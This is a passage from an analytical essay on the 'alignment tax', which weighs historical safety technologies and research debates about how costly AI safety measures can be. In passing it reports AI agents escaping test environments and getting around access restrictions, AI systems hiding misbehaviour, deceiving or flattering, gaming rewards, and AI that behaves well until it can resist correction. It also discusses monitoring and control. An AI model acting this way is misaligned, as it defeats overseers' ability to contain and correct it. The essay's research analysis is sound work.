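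Better brakes may have prevented some deaths on American railways but contributed to others. Aldrich's figures show that coupling and braking killed about 5.0 of every thousand trainmen in 1889 and 2.8 in 1901. Deaths from all other causes rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 per thousand, which cancelled nearly half of the improvement. Railways were busier and trains heavier in 1901, and the figures cannot separate the effect of better brakes from that of growing traffic.

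The equivalent risk for AI is that developers will use a cheap alignment technique to justify deploying more powerful systems or giving them more freedom. In Gan's race model, laboratories likewise respond to better safety research by speeding up. A technique that costs developers nothing will spread quickly but may leave the total danger about the same.

### What separated voluntary from forced adoption

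The table compares the cases. The "time taken" runs from the first serious use or proposal to general adoption, unless it gives other dates.

| Technology | Extra cost or lost performance | Who bore most of the harm | Use before a general rule | What changed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air brakes, passenger trains | New equipment | Passengers and crews | 95% of cars in 1889 | Public fear of wrecks | About 8 years |
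| Steel rails | Over $80 million extra in the 1870s | Railways, crews and passengers | 80% of track in 1890 | Longer wear and heavier loads | Under 30 years |
| Air brakes, freight trains | With couplers, roughly the same as steel rails | Brakemen | Under 8% of cars in 1889 | A better valve, then the 1893 act | About 40 years |
| Automatic couplers | See freight brakes | Trainmen | About 23% of equipment in 1893 | The 1893 act | 7 years from act to final deadline |
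| Non-poisonous matches | Slightly dearer or less convenient | Factory workers | Partial | National bans, the Berne Convention, the US tax | 41 years from Finland's ban to the US tax taking effect |
| Seat belts | Small | Drivers and passengers | 2–14% of 1956 Fords | State laws, then a federal standard | 12 years from Ford's campaign |
| Airbags | A few hundred dollars | Drivers and passengers | About 10,000 cars in 1974–76 | Federal rules and growing demand | 24 years |
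| CFC substitutes | From a saving to several times the price | People everywhere | Mostly in spray cans | The Montreal Protocol | 9 years from signing to phase-out in industrial countries |
| Double hulls | 10–20% of building cost | Coastal communities and wildlife | A few per cent of tankers | The 1990 act and international rules | 20–25 years |
| Miner's safety lamp | Dimmer light | Miners | Widespread | Access to gassy seams | A few years |

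Adoption depended less on the size of the cost than on whether the company paying for the safer technology, or its customers, got enough back. Railways willingly spent more than $80 million on steel rails, while match companies stayed with white phosphorus to save a little on each box. Passengers wanted effective brakes, and mine owners wanted the coal that the lamp let them reach, but freight shippers had little reason to care whether brakemen lost fingers.

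Ford's experience shows that even buyers who are themselves at risk will pay for safety only if they believe that the danger applies to them and that the product will help. Most drivers never have a serious crash, so a seat belt they never need looks like wasted money. Protection against rare AI failures that customers would seldom notice would be even harder to sell.

When the harm fell on outsiders, a substitute spread freely only where it was cheap or consumers could easily avoid the old product, as with spray cans. This supports making alignment competitive, but it also supports regulation, since the other safer technologies that protected workers or outsiders, except the lamp, came into general use only after a rule. Double hulls give some support to Christiano's view that coordination is easier when safety requires a smaller sacrifice, since governments rejected them in 1978 but accepted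 them after a large spill made the expense seem worthwhile. None of the cases tests his doubt that governments could hold back systems ten times as efficient as the safe ones, because even the more expensive CFC substitutes made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator or car.

The successful rules covered things that could be checked. Inspectors could look at a coupler or a hull, and a chemist could test a match for white phosphorus. When a rule vaguely required a "sufficient" number of brakes, enforcement failed until Congress specified a number. No comparable test can establish whether an AI system is trying to do what its users intend. Regulators could check whether a developer had run certain tests or used a certain technique, but that would be closer to inspecting the ventilation in Swedish match factories, where workers continued to fall ill, than to banning white phosphorus.

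The rules also applied to foreign rivals wherever those rivals mattered. The American match law banned imports, safety standards for cars applied to imported models, and the Oil Pollution Act covered any ship that entered American waters. American railways hardly needed such protection, because a foreign company could not carry freight from Chicago to New York on its own track. A country can similarly control which AI models companies sell within its borders, but this does not stop a developer elsewhere from building a dangerous one. Import rules would therefore protect a careful developer's sales better than they would protect the public.

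### Famous cases and repeated accidents

Historians and regulators write most about dangers that became scandals and led to laws, and less about companies that quietly bought safer equipment, so forced adoption looks more common than it is. The block system, which keeps trains apart by letting only one at a time into each section of track, is a less famous example of a safety technology that spread without a federal requirement. In 1903 federal regulators asked Congress to require it, and ten years later Congress still had not. But McChord reported that railways increased the length of track with block signals from 48,743 miles in 1906 to 76,410 in 1911.

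The bias can also run the other way. People may have forgotten safer technologies that were too expensive for anyone to adopt and that no government required. The famous cases leave out many of these failures, so they may make laws look more reliable than they are. The success rate of rules in a list like this one is therefore a poor estimate of their success rate with AI.

Another difference is that societies had time to learn from these harms. Coupling accidents injured thousands of workers every year, which gave reformers statistics, engineers many failures to study, and Congress many chances to act. Match workers developed the disease for more than half a century before most countries banned its cause. Even the *Exxon Valdez* spill left coastlines elsewhere undamaged and the tanker industry in business. Societies could respond late because no single accident was large enough to prevent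 a response.

An AI catastrophe might not leave that opportunity. But smaller failures may come first, and developers can act on them faster than the railways did. In 2026, OpenAI slowed or paused its work within weeks of models escaping their test environments, although nobody was known to have suffered serious physical harm. But if the most dangerous systems behave well until they are powerful enough to resist correction, earlier accidents will not reveal the faults that make those systems dangerous.

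## Whether the requirement is too demanding for research

Researchers who use the competitiveness requirement to filter their ideas might discard alignment techniques that a law or a later improvement would have brought into use. Similarly, a naval architect in 1980 who worked only on designs that tanker owners would choose freely would have ignored the double hull, which American law required ten years later. Several critics think the filter is too strict for this or related reasons, while others worry that a technique competitive enough to pass it could make matters worse.

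### The risk of wasted years

In January 2019, the AI Alignment Forum republished *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, the post in which Christiano had set out his three desiderata. A comment published with it, apparently by Shah, objected that they seem very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano planned to aim for something that researchers know would be sufficient, and to weaken the aim only if they find a fundamental obstacle. The commenter thought such an obstacle would be very hard to recognise, so researchers might spend years trying to build a system they could show to be robust, without succeeding or learning that it was impossible. Meanwhile, the systems that developers actually trained might be robust enough never to fail catastrophically.

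The commenter's example concerns security, but the same thing could happen with competitiveness. Suppose a method of supervising AI systems adds 5% to their cost at every size. It fails Christiano's sublinear criterion, so a team spends five years trying to make the percentage fall as the systems grow, and fails without learning why. If developers would have accepted 5% all along, the team should have spent those years making the method more reliable.

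Christiano anticipated the complaint that his standard was too demanding and gave two reasons for keeping it. First, he thought there was a significant chance that the goals were achievable or nearly so, because he saw no fundamental obstruction yet and it is very hard to say in advance what is impossible. Second, if an obstruction did exist, understanding it in detail would help researchers choose less ambitious goals and help society build institutions to cope with what alignment cannot do.

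His second reason depends on researchers finding the obstruction, which the commenter doubted would happen. The commenter was pessimistic about finding one through conceptual thinking, but was less confident in this view because such thinking had occasionally been very important. Shah's general outlook fits the comment. AI Impacts, a research group that interviewed him, reported that he had more faith than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that AI researchers would fix problems as they came up, and less faith that anyone could prove AI systems safe.

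How much the filter costs depends on what researchers would do without it. Suppose a strict programme has a probability *s* of producing a technique that every developer will adopt. A more modest programme has a probability *m* of producing a technique that works, and developers will then adopt it with probability *a*. The strict programme is the better bet if

*s* > *ma*.

If *m* is 60% and *a* is 50%, the strict programme needs more than a 30% chance of success. If *a* is only 10%, it needs more than 6%. The filter is therefore easiest to defend when developers are very unlikely to accept extra costs.

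### Whether anyone could prove the standard impossible

Christiano and the computer scientist Wei Dai discussed this problem in the comments on Christiano's later post *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019). Dai compared alignment with cryptography. A single flaw is enough to show that a cipher is insecure, but showing that it is secure means ruling out every flaw, and in practice cryptographers rely on many clever people having tried and failed to break it. Showing that no cipher faster than a given speed can be secure would require finding a flaw in every possible cipher that fast, and Dai wrote that nobody knew how to prove anything like that.

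The claim that no aligned AI can compete with an unaligned one has the same form, because it covers every possible design. Dai concluded that competitive alignment could easily be impossible even if there is no clear argument that it is. Christiano replied that impossible design problems often come with an argument that they are impossible, though he granted that researchers might be out of luck. He also thought it would be easier to find out whether it is possible to build an AI that people could *know* to be aligned.

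Researchers have since proved some limits on alignment. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers for a 2026 conference. One proves that aligning an AI to all human values is intractable, and that agents with limited resources in sufficiently complex environments will inevitably find ways to earn reward without doing what people wanted. The other shows that corrigibility, roughly a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down, is among the few objectives that escape the main limit. It also gives guarantees for corrigibility. Christiano hoped an obstruction would help in this way, by directing researchers towards a goal they can reach. But these limits apply whether or not an aligned system has rivals, so they do not establish how large the alignment tax must be.

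### Solving the uncompetitive problem first

Dai also suggested changing the order of work. He thought researchers should first look for an aligned AI without requiring it to be competitive.

In his post, Christiano imagined a box called Opt. Given any program that scores strings of *n* bits, Opt finds the highest-scoring string using only *n* times the computation needed to score one string. For 50-bit strings, that is equivalent to scoring 50 strings, whereas trying every string would mean scoring about a quadrillion. Someone could build a powerful unaligned AI by using Opt twice, first to find a program that predicts the AI's observations and rewards, and then to find a way of acting that earns high reward according to that program. Such an AI might seize influence to control its own rewards. Christiano asked whether researchers could use Opt to build an aligned AI that was almost as efficient.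 Ideally, the overhead would meet his sublinear criterion, and at worst it would be a constant factor.

Iterated amplification seems to fail this test because it trains a long sequence of systems, each needing its own use of Opt. Christiano noted that it might pass if each system is twice the size of the one that supervises it. The resources needed, counted back from the last system, would then form the series 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, so the whole sequence would need only about twice as much as the last system alone.

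Dai proposed first trying to design an aligned AI that is allowed many more uses of Opt, or much more training data, than the unaligned one. Any competitive solution would also solve this easier problem, so failing to solve it would be fairly strong evidence that a competitive solution is impossible or beyond human ability. It would also be informative if someone proposed a design and nobody could determine whether it was aligned.

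Christiano answered that without competitiveness the problem becomes poorly defined. It is unclear, for example, whether a fast imitation of a human would count as a solution. Dai guessed that it would not, since the imitation might have selfish goals. Christiano also doubted that the difficulties of the easier problem, without the requirement, would resemble those of the real one. He was willing to relax the requirement, for example by allowing any polynomial slowdown, but not to drop it.

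Allowing a polynomial slowdown is very generous. If the aligned system may take the square of the unaligned system's running time, a task that takes the unaligned system a million steps could take the aligned one a trillion. No company would sell such a product, and the allowance is far looser than the sublinear criterion of 2017. Christiano was therefore willing to accept slowdowns in a research problem that would be absurd in a finished system.

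Dai's proposal is most useful if researchers fail, because a technique that succeeds only with unlimited resources may have nothing in common with a competitive one. However, some safety techniques need less computation after further development. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers added 23.7% to computation, and their successor added about 1%. A strict competitiveness requirement could have ended work on the first version before it led to the second, although an overhead of 23.7% is far smaller than what Dai would have allowed.

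### Trade-offs that no technique escapes

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, objected to rejecting proposals merely because they make a system less capable. He compared the trade-off to a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end and the reverse at the other, and argued that every approach to AGI will have such dials.

- *Testing.* Some testing makes a system more capable because developers learn how it works. Beyond that point, more testing uses staff and computation that could have gone into the next system.
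- *Human review.* An AI works faster if people never pause it, and it can do more if it may carry out plans that people do not understand.
- *Resources.* Money, extra computers and unrestricted internet access make an AI more capable, but they also make a failure harder to contain.
- *Laws and customs.* An AI that follows norms cautiously will pass up some actions that would have been very effective.

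These four examples do not prove that trade-offs are inevitable, but they come from decisions that every developer has to make, whatever its alignment technique. A developer could avoid the trade-off over testing only if further tests had no safety value. This could happen if everyone were already certain the system was safe, which is hard to imagine, or if the system could hide its faults from any test. In the second case, the safer choice would be not to release the system, which is a much larger sacrifice than doing more tests.

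Byrnes's argument is strong against requiring alignment to cost nothing. It is weaker against the sublinear criterion, which some of his dials could meet and others could not. For example, if an AI takes a million actions a day and a person spends ten seconds approving each one, the review takes about 350 people working eight-hour days. Ten million actions would take 3,500 people, so the share of spending that goes to human review does not fall, and it rises if computation gets cheaper while wages do not. Checking a fixed number of randomly chosen actions would keep the cost down, but it would miss more of the bad ones.

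Byrnes suggested asking two questions about a proposal. The first is whether an unsafe AI could do things that the safe one could not do even with extra time, money and computation, in which case the alignment tax on those things is infinite. The second is whether the safe AI is too weak even to do superhuman research on AI safety. He would reject a proposal outright only if both answers were yes. Among the remaining proposals, he thought a lower tax was better.

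This filter is much weaker than Christiano's. It would keep a system that was ten times as expensive as its rivals, as long as it could eventually do the same work. It would also keep a system that could never do some kinds of work but was good at safety research.

### Low cost or easy enforcement

Koen Holtman, commenting on Byrnes's argument, agreed that trade-offs are inevitable but rejected "the lower the better". He thought people on the forum usually assumed that alignment has to be commercially viable, and so ignored the forces that can restrain selfish behaviour. People who design laws or agreements want safety measures that they can make selfish developers use, so inspectors have to be able to tell whether a developer is using them. The burden on the developer is secondary, and Holtman expected some developers to complain about any rule.

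Byrnes agreed that it helps if outsiders can check a dial's setting, and he added the point to his article. But he thought low cost and easy checking were separate advantages. People are more likely to pay a 0.1% tax than an 80% tax, even if both are compulsory, because evasion can mean hiring lawyers, paying fines, getting bad publicity or moving abroad, which can be worth it to avoid an 80% tax. He thought perfect enforcement was especially unlikely for AGI research, because people could do it secretly on some of the billions of graphics chips already scattered around the world.

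A simple calculation supports both of them. Suppose a developer that skips a required technique pays a fine of 20% of its revenue if inspectors catch it. One technique costs 3% of revenue, and inspectors notice its absence one time in ten. The expected fine is 2% of revenue, so a developer that cares only about money will skip the technique. A second technique costs 15% of revenue, but inspectors notice its absence nine times in ten. The expected fine is 18%, so the developer will use it. If researchers could cut the cost of the first technique to 1%, the developer would use that one too, even if inspections didn't improve.

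A researcher who filters ideas only by cost would choose the 3% technique and overlook that the 15% one is easier to enforce. Holtman's point is therefore a good reason to consider ease of enforcement as well as cost. Cost still matters, especially where no authority can impose a fine.

### What a less competitive solution still has to do

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Christiano's ideal out of his definition of success in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*. He considered the problem solved if people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely use those agents' main beneficial abilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have avoided losing control to AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions. He defined superintelligence as AI vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task.

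He thought *adequately competitive safety* was enough, meaning that the alignment tax is low enough, given the competition that actually exists, that nobody loses control. His definition does not require *fully competitive safety*, which would let a careful developer keep pace with extremely reckless ones all the way to the most powerful AI anyone could build, and would therefore require an extremely low tax. He pointed out that even reckless developers have a reason to avoid losing control of their own systems, so better information about the risks, or safety techniques shared by others, might make them more careful.

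This definition still demands a great deal. It excludes systems that are safe only because they can do little, so it contains a performance requirement, although it compares the system with human experts rather than with its rivals. Developers must also reach this point before anyone loses control, so how quickly they need to get there depends on the actual race. A technique's overhead matters mainly through its effect on the outcome of that race, so a 50% overhead could be adequate among a few cautious developers but inadequate among twenty reckless ones.

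Carlsmith also acknowledged how little his definition guarantees. One developer could solve the problem in his sense and still be too late if a dangerous AI had already escaped elsewhere, more reckless developers held most of the power, or the solution could not keep up in an ongoing race. He thought such a solution was worth having anyway, since it would give the developer safe, superintelligent help with designing the next systems, improving coordination between developers and dealing with other urgent dangers.

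A developer with a long enough lead could tolerate a large overhead in a safe AI assistant, because a system too slow to sell could still finish important alignment research before rivals caught up. The resulting technique would then face the same competition, so using a safe assistant only postpones the competitiveness requirement.

People disagree about whether such an assistant would be easier to align than the systems it is meant to help with. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes developers first building an AI they can trust as much as they would trust the most trustworthy and competent people, then having it solve the remaining problems. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that a system able to do so much difficult work so quickly would already be superhuman, and that making it safe would be about as hard as solving the whole problem.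 *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* partly answers this objection. It argues that an AI with intermediate abilities that follows instructions safely can have somewhat flawed motives without causing disaster, whereas small flaws could be disastrous in an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. But a flaw that leads an assistant to do subtly bad safety research could still be serious, because its successors would inherit the result.

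### If no known technique would be competitive

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a draft that he doubted any proposed combination of techniques would make superintelligent systems both aligned and competitive. To be competitive, iterated amplification must be able to reproduce every kind of thinking that an unaligned system can do, and he thought it probably can't. Transparency tools can at best give people the most understandable explanation of what a network is doing. If the network relies on concepts too complicated or alien for any human to understand, developers who insist on understanding it will have to settle for a much weaker system.

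Byrnes asked whether Shlegeris was worried about any tax, even 1%, or about techniques that stop working above some level of capability. The examples suggest the latter. A developer can often make up for a 1% tax by buying more chips, but more chips will not help if people cannot understand what they are supposed to approve.

If Shlegeris is right, no technique now available is competitive at every level, so requiring this cannot help researchers choose between existing techniques. He still thought work on those techniques was useful. They might be enough for slightly superhuman systems that could take over alignment research. They might also work on stronger systems in practice, if networks happen to learn concepts that people can understand. Work on them might produce parts of a better scheme, or teach researchers and their organisations skills that a better scheme will need. He acknowledged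 that a new idea could make all of this work obsolete, as deep learning had done to much of the earlier research on computer vision and language.

He wanted researchers to say clearly which of these benefits they were claiming. Someone who calls a technique "useful for alignment" may mean that it will contribute to a solution or that it will work on superintelligence by itself. Christiano's filter helps even if nothing passes it, because it makes people state where they expect a technique to fail.

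If the limits were permanent, better alignment techniques could not remove the incentive to build unaligned superintelligence. Somebody would have to keep developers below the capability level at which the techniques fail. Christiano thought that giving up superhuman performance would waste a huge amount of value, and that the restraint would last only while everyone with access to AI agreed to it. Shlegeris's doubts rest on two plausible arguments about what humans can understand rather than on a proof, but they are a reason to work on coordination as well as techniques.

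### When cheap safety makes things worse

Some critics object that the requirement treats the race as a fact to which alignment must adapt. Researchers who promise a technique that makes AI no less competitive may encourage governments to wait for it instead of regulating. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that MIRI was more willing than Christiano to settle for aligned AI that could not compete with unaligned AI. Christiano's best answer is that he wanted to keep the competitive disadvantage small partly to make coordination easier, so research on such techniques need not replace efforts to regulate. The research could still weaken those efforts if politicians mistake its goal for a forecast.

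In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because it would not prevent the fall but would let her climb higher first, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. In the same way, if AI is certain to fail disastrously at some point, and if failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, then a safety measure that delays the first disaster also makes it worse. The philosophers count a failure as disastrous if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not make the instruments more dangerous later.

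The argument does not need failure to be completely certain. Suppose AI without a safety measure will cause a disaster with harm *h*. With the measure, there is a probability *p* that no disaster ever happens, and otherwise a later one causes a greater harm *H*. Counting only this harm, the measure is worth having if

*p* > 1 − *h*/*H*.

If the later disaster would be ten times as bad, the measure needs more than a 90% chance of preventing it altogether.

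Cappelen and colleagues doubted that safety could become that reliable, because safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment. Each step towards perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if protection improved as fast as the danger grew, a brief lapse would do more harm as AI became more powerful.

The comparison with the climber is weakest after the first fall. An injured climber stops, but developers might repair the fault and continue. Withholding safety would then add an early disaster without preventing the later one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is larger, but it is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They reply that nobody can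 be sure the later disasters will happen, and that an early one might lead people to take precautions. They also suggest that AI that seems safe could attract more funding and so bring the final disaster sooner.

In Gan's race model, better safety research reduces risk but also leads laboratories to move faster, which cancels only about a quarter of the reduction. Safety measures are still worthwhile in that model, although other assumptions could reverse the result.

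The argument of Cappelen and colleagues applies most strongly to unreliable techniques that place little burden on developers. A burdensome technique slows development, so AI is less powerful when the technique fails. A less burdensome one spreads quickly, lets development continue at full speed, and may displace better techniques. *Quotes*, a collection of warnings about how AI safety work could backfire, includes an interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He worried that people might get excited about an approach that fails and neglect one that would have worked, or might think the problem was closer to being solved than it was.

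Christiano's other two desiderata, security and scalability, address this danger. A technique that met all three would keep working as AI became more powerful, so the assumption that it is certain to fail would no longer hold. A technique that is competitive but not scalable is much more like the climber's chalk. Researchers who find all three too demanding should therefore be more reluctant to give up scalability than competitiveness, at least if the technique would fail without warning.

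## How large an alignment cost can be afforded

Whether a developer can afford an alignment technique depends on how much it costs, which work it applies to and how long the cost lasts. For example, a technique that doubles the cost of every answer a chatbot gives is a much heavier burden than one that doubles the cost of a single research project, but a strict competitiveness requirement rules out both.

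### Safety tax functions

In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) applied to AI the *safety tax function*, an idea he had developed for dangerous technologies in general. The function gives the amount of safety work a technology needs at each level of capability. If developers have spent a total of *C* on capability and need to have spent *S* on safety to prevent a disaster, the required tax is *S*/*C*. At a tax of 10%, they must spend $1 on safety for every $10 on capability.

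Developers can solve some safety problems once, just as fire-resistant materials also work in buildings much larger than those their inventors had in mind. Other problems, such as computer security, never end, because new kinds of software keep giving attackers new ways in. Many problems have both a one-time part and an ongoing part. Suppose a solution costs $2 billion to find and 1% of capability spending to apply. The tax is 21% of that spending if it totals $10 billion, but 1.2% if it totals $1 trillion.

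The tax usually peaks partway through a technology's development. A weak technology needs little protection and a mature one needs only upkeep, but in between developers must also fund safety research. Cotton-Barratt guessed that the height of the peak most affects whether developers can coordinate to bear the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and the level at which the tax finally settles. Christiano's sublinear criterion concerns only that final level, so a technique could meet it and still impose too high a tax at the peak.

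A sudden rise in the alignment tax is hard to pay for because the developer has to catch up all at once. Suppose a company has spent $100 billion on capability and $5 billion on safety, and its newest model raises the required safety spending from 5% to 15% of capability spending. The company now needs another $10 billion of safety work before it can safely go further. If it spends $50 billion a year, that work would take its entire budget for about ten weeks. If the requirement had instead risen gradually while the company spent its next $100 billion on capability, safety would have taken a fifth of its budget over that period.

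The required tax also depends on how much risk people will accept. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses Gan's takeoff model, in which racing laboratories devote a tenth as much computation to safety as to capability research, a tax of 10%. Under the common rule, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, the safety share stays the same, but capability research shrinks so much that the tax exceeds 8,000%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that the tax can become enormous when capability research shrinks, even if safety research doesn't grow.

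### Where the peak might be for AI

Better solar panels don't help anyone do research or negotiate treaties, but better AI might do both. Cotton-Barratt therefore expected AI to change its own safety tax. Suppose automation multiplies the output of each dollar of capability research by *a* and of each dollar of safety research by *b*. A required tax of *t* then becomes

*t* × *a*/*b*.

If *t* is 10%, the tax rises to 50% when *a* is 10 and *b* is 2, and falls to 2% when *a* is 2 and *b* is 10. AI could also make a high tax easier to bear by helping companies or governments coordinate, but only if that help arrives before the peak.

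Cotton-Barratt thought the alignment tax would probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He expected the tax to be low for early AGI, because a system about as good as people at research and planning would struggle to gain power of its own or run a leading laboratory in secret. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to align it. Between these stages, AI may do some kinds of research at superhuman levels and others poorly, so this is when capability research is most likely to outpace safety research.

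There are reasons to expect capability research to speed up before safety research, though the reverse is possible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. Capability researchers can usually tell from a test score whether a change worked.

The claim that the tax will fall again is less secure. Cotton-Barratt based it partly on the assumption that strongly superintelligent systems would be philosophically competent "in some sense". Will Aldred, commenting on the post, gave only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligence would be competent enough by default, even if it tried to do what its developers intended. He pointed out that OpenAI's o1 model had improved much more on questions with clear answers than on open-ended writing.

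Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment research needs only the weaker skill of reasoning well about questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. Developers could train for this skill on toy problems whose answers they know. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that skill at toy problems carries over to real ones. If it doesn't, the high tax could last much longer than he expected.

He was not very confident about any of this, and his low estimate for early AGI covers only the cost of preventing an existential catastrophe. Lesser failures already led OpenAI to pause twice and add a lot of monitoring in 2026. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This would be expected if the required tax were still rising.

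### AI that does alignment research

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that AI systems used for alignment research could bear a much larger performance tax than products, perhaps 10-fold or even 100-fold, because customers will not leave a developer whose internal research assistant is expensive to run.

Suppose an unaligned assistant could do the alignment work for a new AI system using computation worth 1% of the system's development cost. A 1,000% tax adds another 10%, so the work costs 11% of what the system costs to develop, or about 10% of the two combined. A 10,000% tax raises the cost of the work to 101%, slightly more than the cost of developing the system. A tax that large is therefore affordable on every generation only if the untaxed work costs much less than 1%.

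The tax also must not grow too much from one generation to the next. If it doubled each time, from 1,000% to 2,000% and then 4,000%, the cost of alignment work would rise from 11% to 21% to 41% of development costs.

The percentage tax would matter much less if a single discovery worked for all future systems. If the research would cost $1 billion without the tax and humanity could raise $200 billion for it in time, humanity could afford even a 10,000% tax, which would bring the total to $101 billion.

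Automated research is currently cheap enough to leave room for a large alignment tax. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid about $4 an hour in model usage for each AI researcher, compared with $150 for a human one. At ten times the price, the AI would cost $40 an hour, still much less than a human, but at a hundred times it would cost $400, which is more. These figures exclude the compute used for the experiments. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), usage and training together cost $22 an hour.

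In Chen and colleagues' *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the AI, which could test and revise about 150 methods for each failure, while the people could not revise theirs. The study checked for lost capability only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so the methods may reduce performance in ways the tests missed.

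Success in an experiment may not carry over to a real product either. Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The agents recovered 97% of the performance that the weak teaching would otherwise have lost, while two human researchers recovered 23%. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no significant improvement.

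Much alignment research has no score to optimise. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike suggested that developers could make up for an AI's poor research judgement by letting it try many ideas and then having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would turn extra computation into better research, but only if replication exposes the errors.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, gave reasons to expect that it often won't. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten safety tests has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. If they share one flaw, the chance is still 50%, and the nine extra tests add cost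 but no information.

A developer could therefore accept a 100-fold tax on alignment research and still be less safe than it thinks. Bowkis and colleagues were especially worried about the final judgement that the next model is safe enough to deploy, because an overconfident mistake there could be catastrophic before anyone noticed it.

### A large tax on a few actions

Developers could also use expensive safety measures only where a failure would be catastrophic. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, gave the example of a system that costs 100 times as much on 0.1% of actions. If all actions normally cost the same, the extra cost is

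0.001 × (100 − 1) = 9.9%.

The money could pay for many more checks, or for a separate model built to be transparent and reliable. Gooen suggested two ways to concentrate this spending on critical work. Developers could identify the most critical tasks, such as work on frontier AI models or on the databases of a nuclear weapons programme. They could also organise work so that only a few trusted agents can do anything critical, as companies do when they give a few employees access to the bank account and make everyone else file a request.

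The 9.9% figure holds only if the critical actions are ordinary in size. If they include training the next model, they could account for 2% of all computation, which would raise the overhead to 198%.

It also depends on picking out those actions accurately, and Gooen gave no measurement of how well anyone can do that. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the dangerous actions but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 1.1% of all actions, with ten harmless ones for every dangerous one. The extra cost rises to 109%, and out of a million actions, the filter still misses ten dangerous ones.

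With a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the extra cost would be only 15%. Anthropic's newer classifiers refused about 0.05% of harmless queries, so this accuracy is possible for some kinds of danger. But those classifiers detect dangerous subjects, such as chemical weapons. It is probably harder to recognise that an ordinary-looking command will have catastrophic consequences.

The agent that escaped OpenAI's test environment in September 2026 had a routine search assignment, so a filter that judged assignments by importance would probably have sent that assignment to the cheap system. Restricting what agents can reach is more promising because the developer does not have to predict which assignment will go wrong, but this agent got around such restrictions.

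Research is especially hard to divide into critical and harmless parts. Bowkis and colleagues noted that even a seemingly clear-cut job like testing a model for bad behaviour involves many judgements about what to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* similarly argued that subtle errors could enter anywhere in the work and that double-checking all of it would be impractical.

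Gooen acknowledged that the approach would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, though he did not expect this. Concentrating the tax looks most useful against a single drastic act, such as deleting a critical database, and least useful against harm that builds up through many small decisions.

### A lead spent on one purpose

A developer with a lead can accept a high alignment cost for a while if it needs its system for only one job. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of a plan for a responsible company that is 1–12 months ahead. The company improves its AI until it is capable enough to automate both AI development and safety research. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy enough to take over that work. Such a system might fail as a product, but it could pass Byrnes's minimum test, which makes an exception for safety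 research.

A pause also frees computation for safety work. Using the shares of computation in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a company that moved all its capability research to safety would raise safety's share from 5% to 55%, or 11 times as much. Suppose the job would take an unaligned system two weeks on the original 5%. An aligned system that needed 100 times as much computation would take almost four years on that share, but only 18 weeks on 55%. A company with a six-month lead would have time for that.

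The calculation assumes that more chips always speed up the work. The roadmap predicts that human understanding will come to limit the pace, because people will have to follow the research well enough to know that it is correct. If people needed a year to check the results, a six-month lead would be too short however many chips the company had.

A leading developer can also absorb the alignment tax only while its lead lasts. According to the roadmap, if the tax stays high, competitors that are racing hard will not adopt the leader's technique, and they might overtake a leader that keeps using it. Unless regulation or sabotage stops those competitors, the leader has to stay ahead or find a technique with a lower tax. The roadmap says that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows its plan, because such a short lead allows too little safety work.

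### What a safety budget buys

A developer may be able to give up much more for safety than it is willing to. Shlegeris analysed this tradeoff in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). People who want a safer outcome can either develop techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss. Which of these helps depends on how the developer chooses its safety measures.

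Shlegeris used the term *rushed reasonable developer* for a company that understands the risks and wants to avoid them but has a reason to hurry, such as a reckless competitor a year behind. It chooses the measures that reduce risk most for each unit of usefulness lost. Suppose it will give up to 8% of its usefulness. Monitoring its own AI agents reduces usefulness by 2% and the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points. More testing reduces them by 5% and five points, and a public certification scheme by 8% and one point. The company chooses monitoring and testing, which together lower the risk by nine points.

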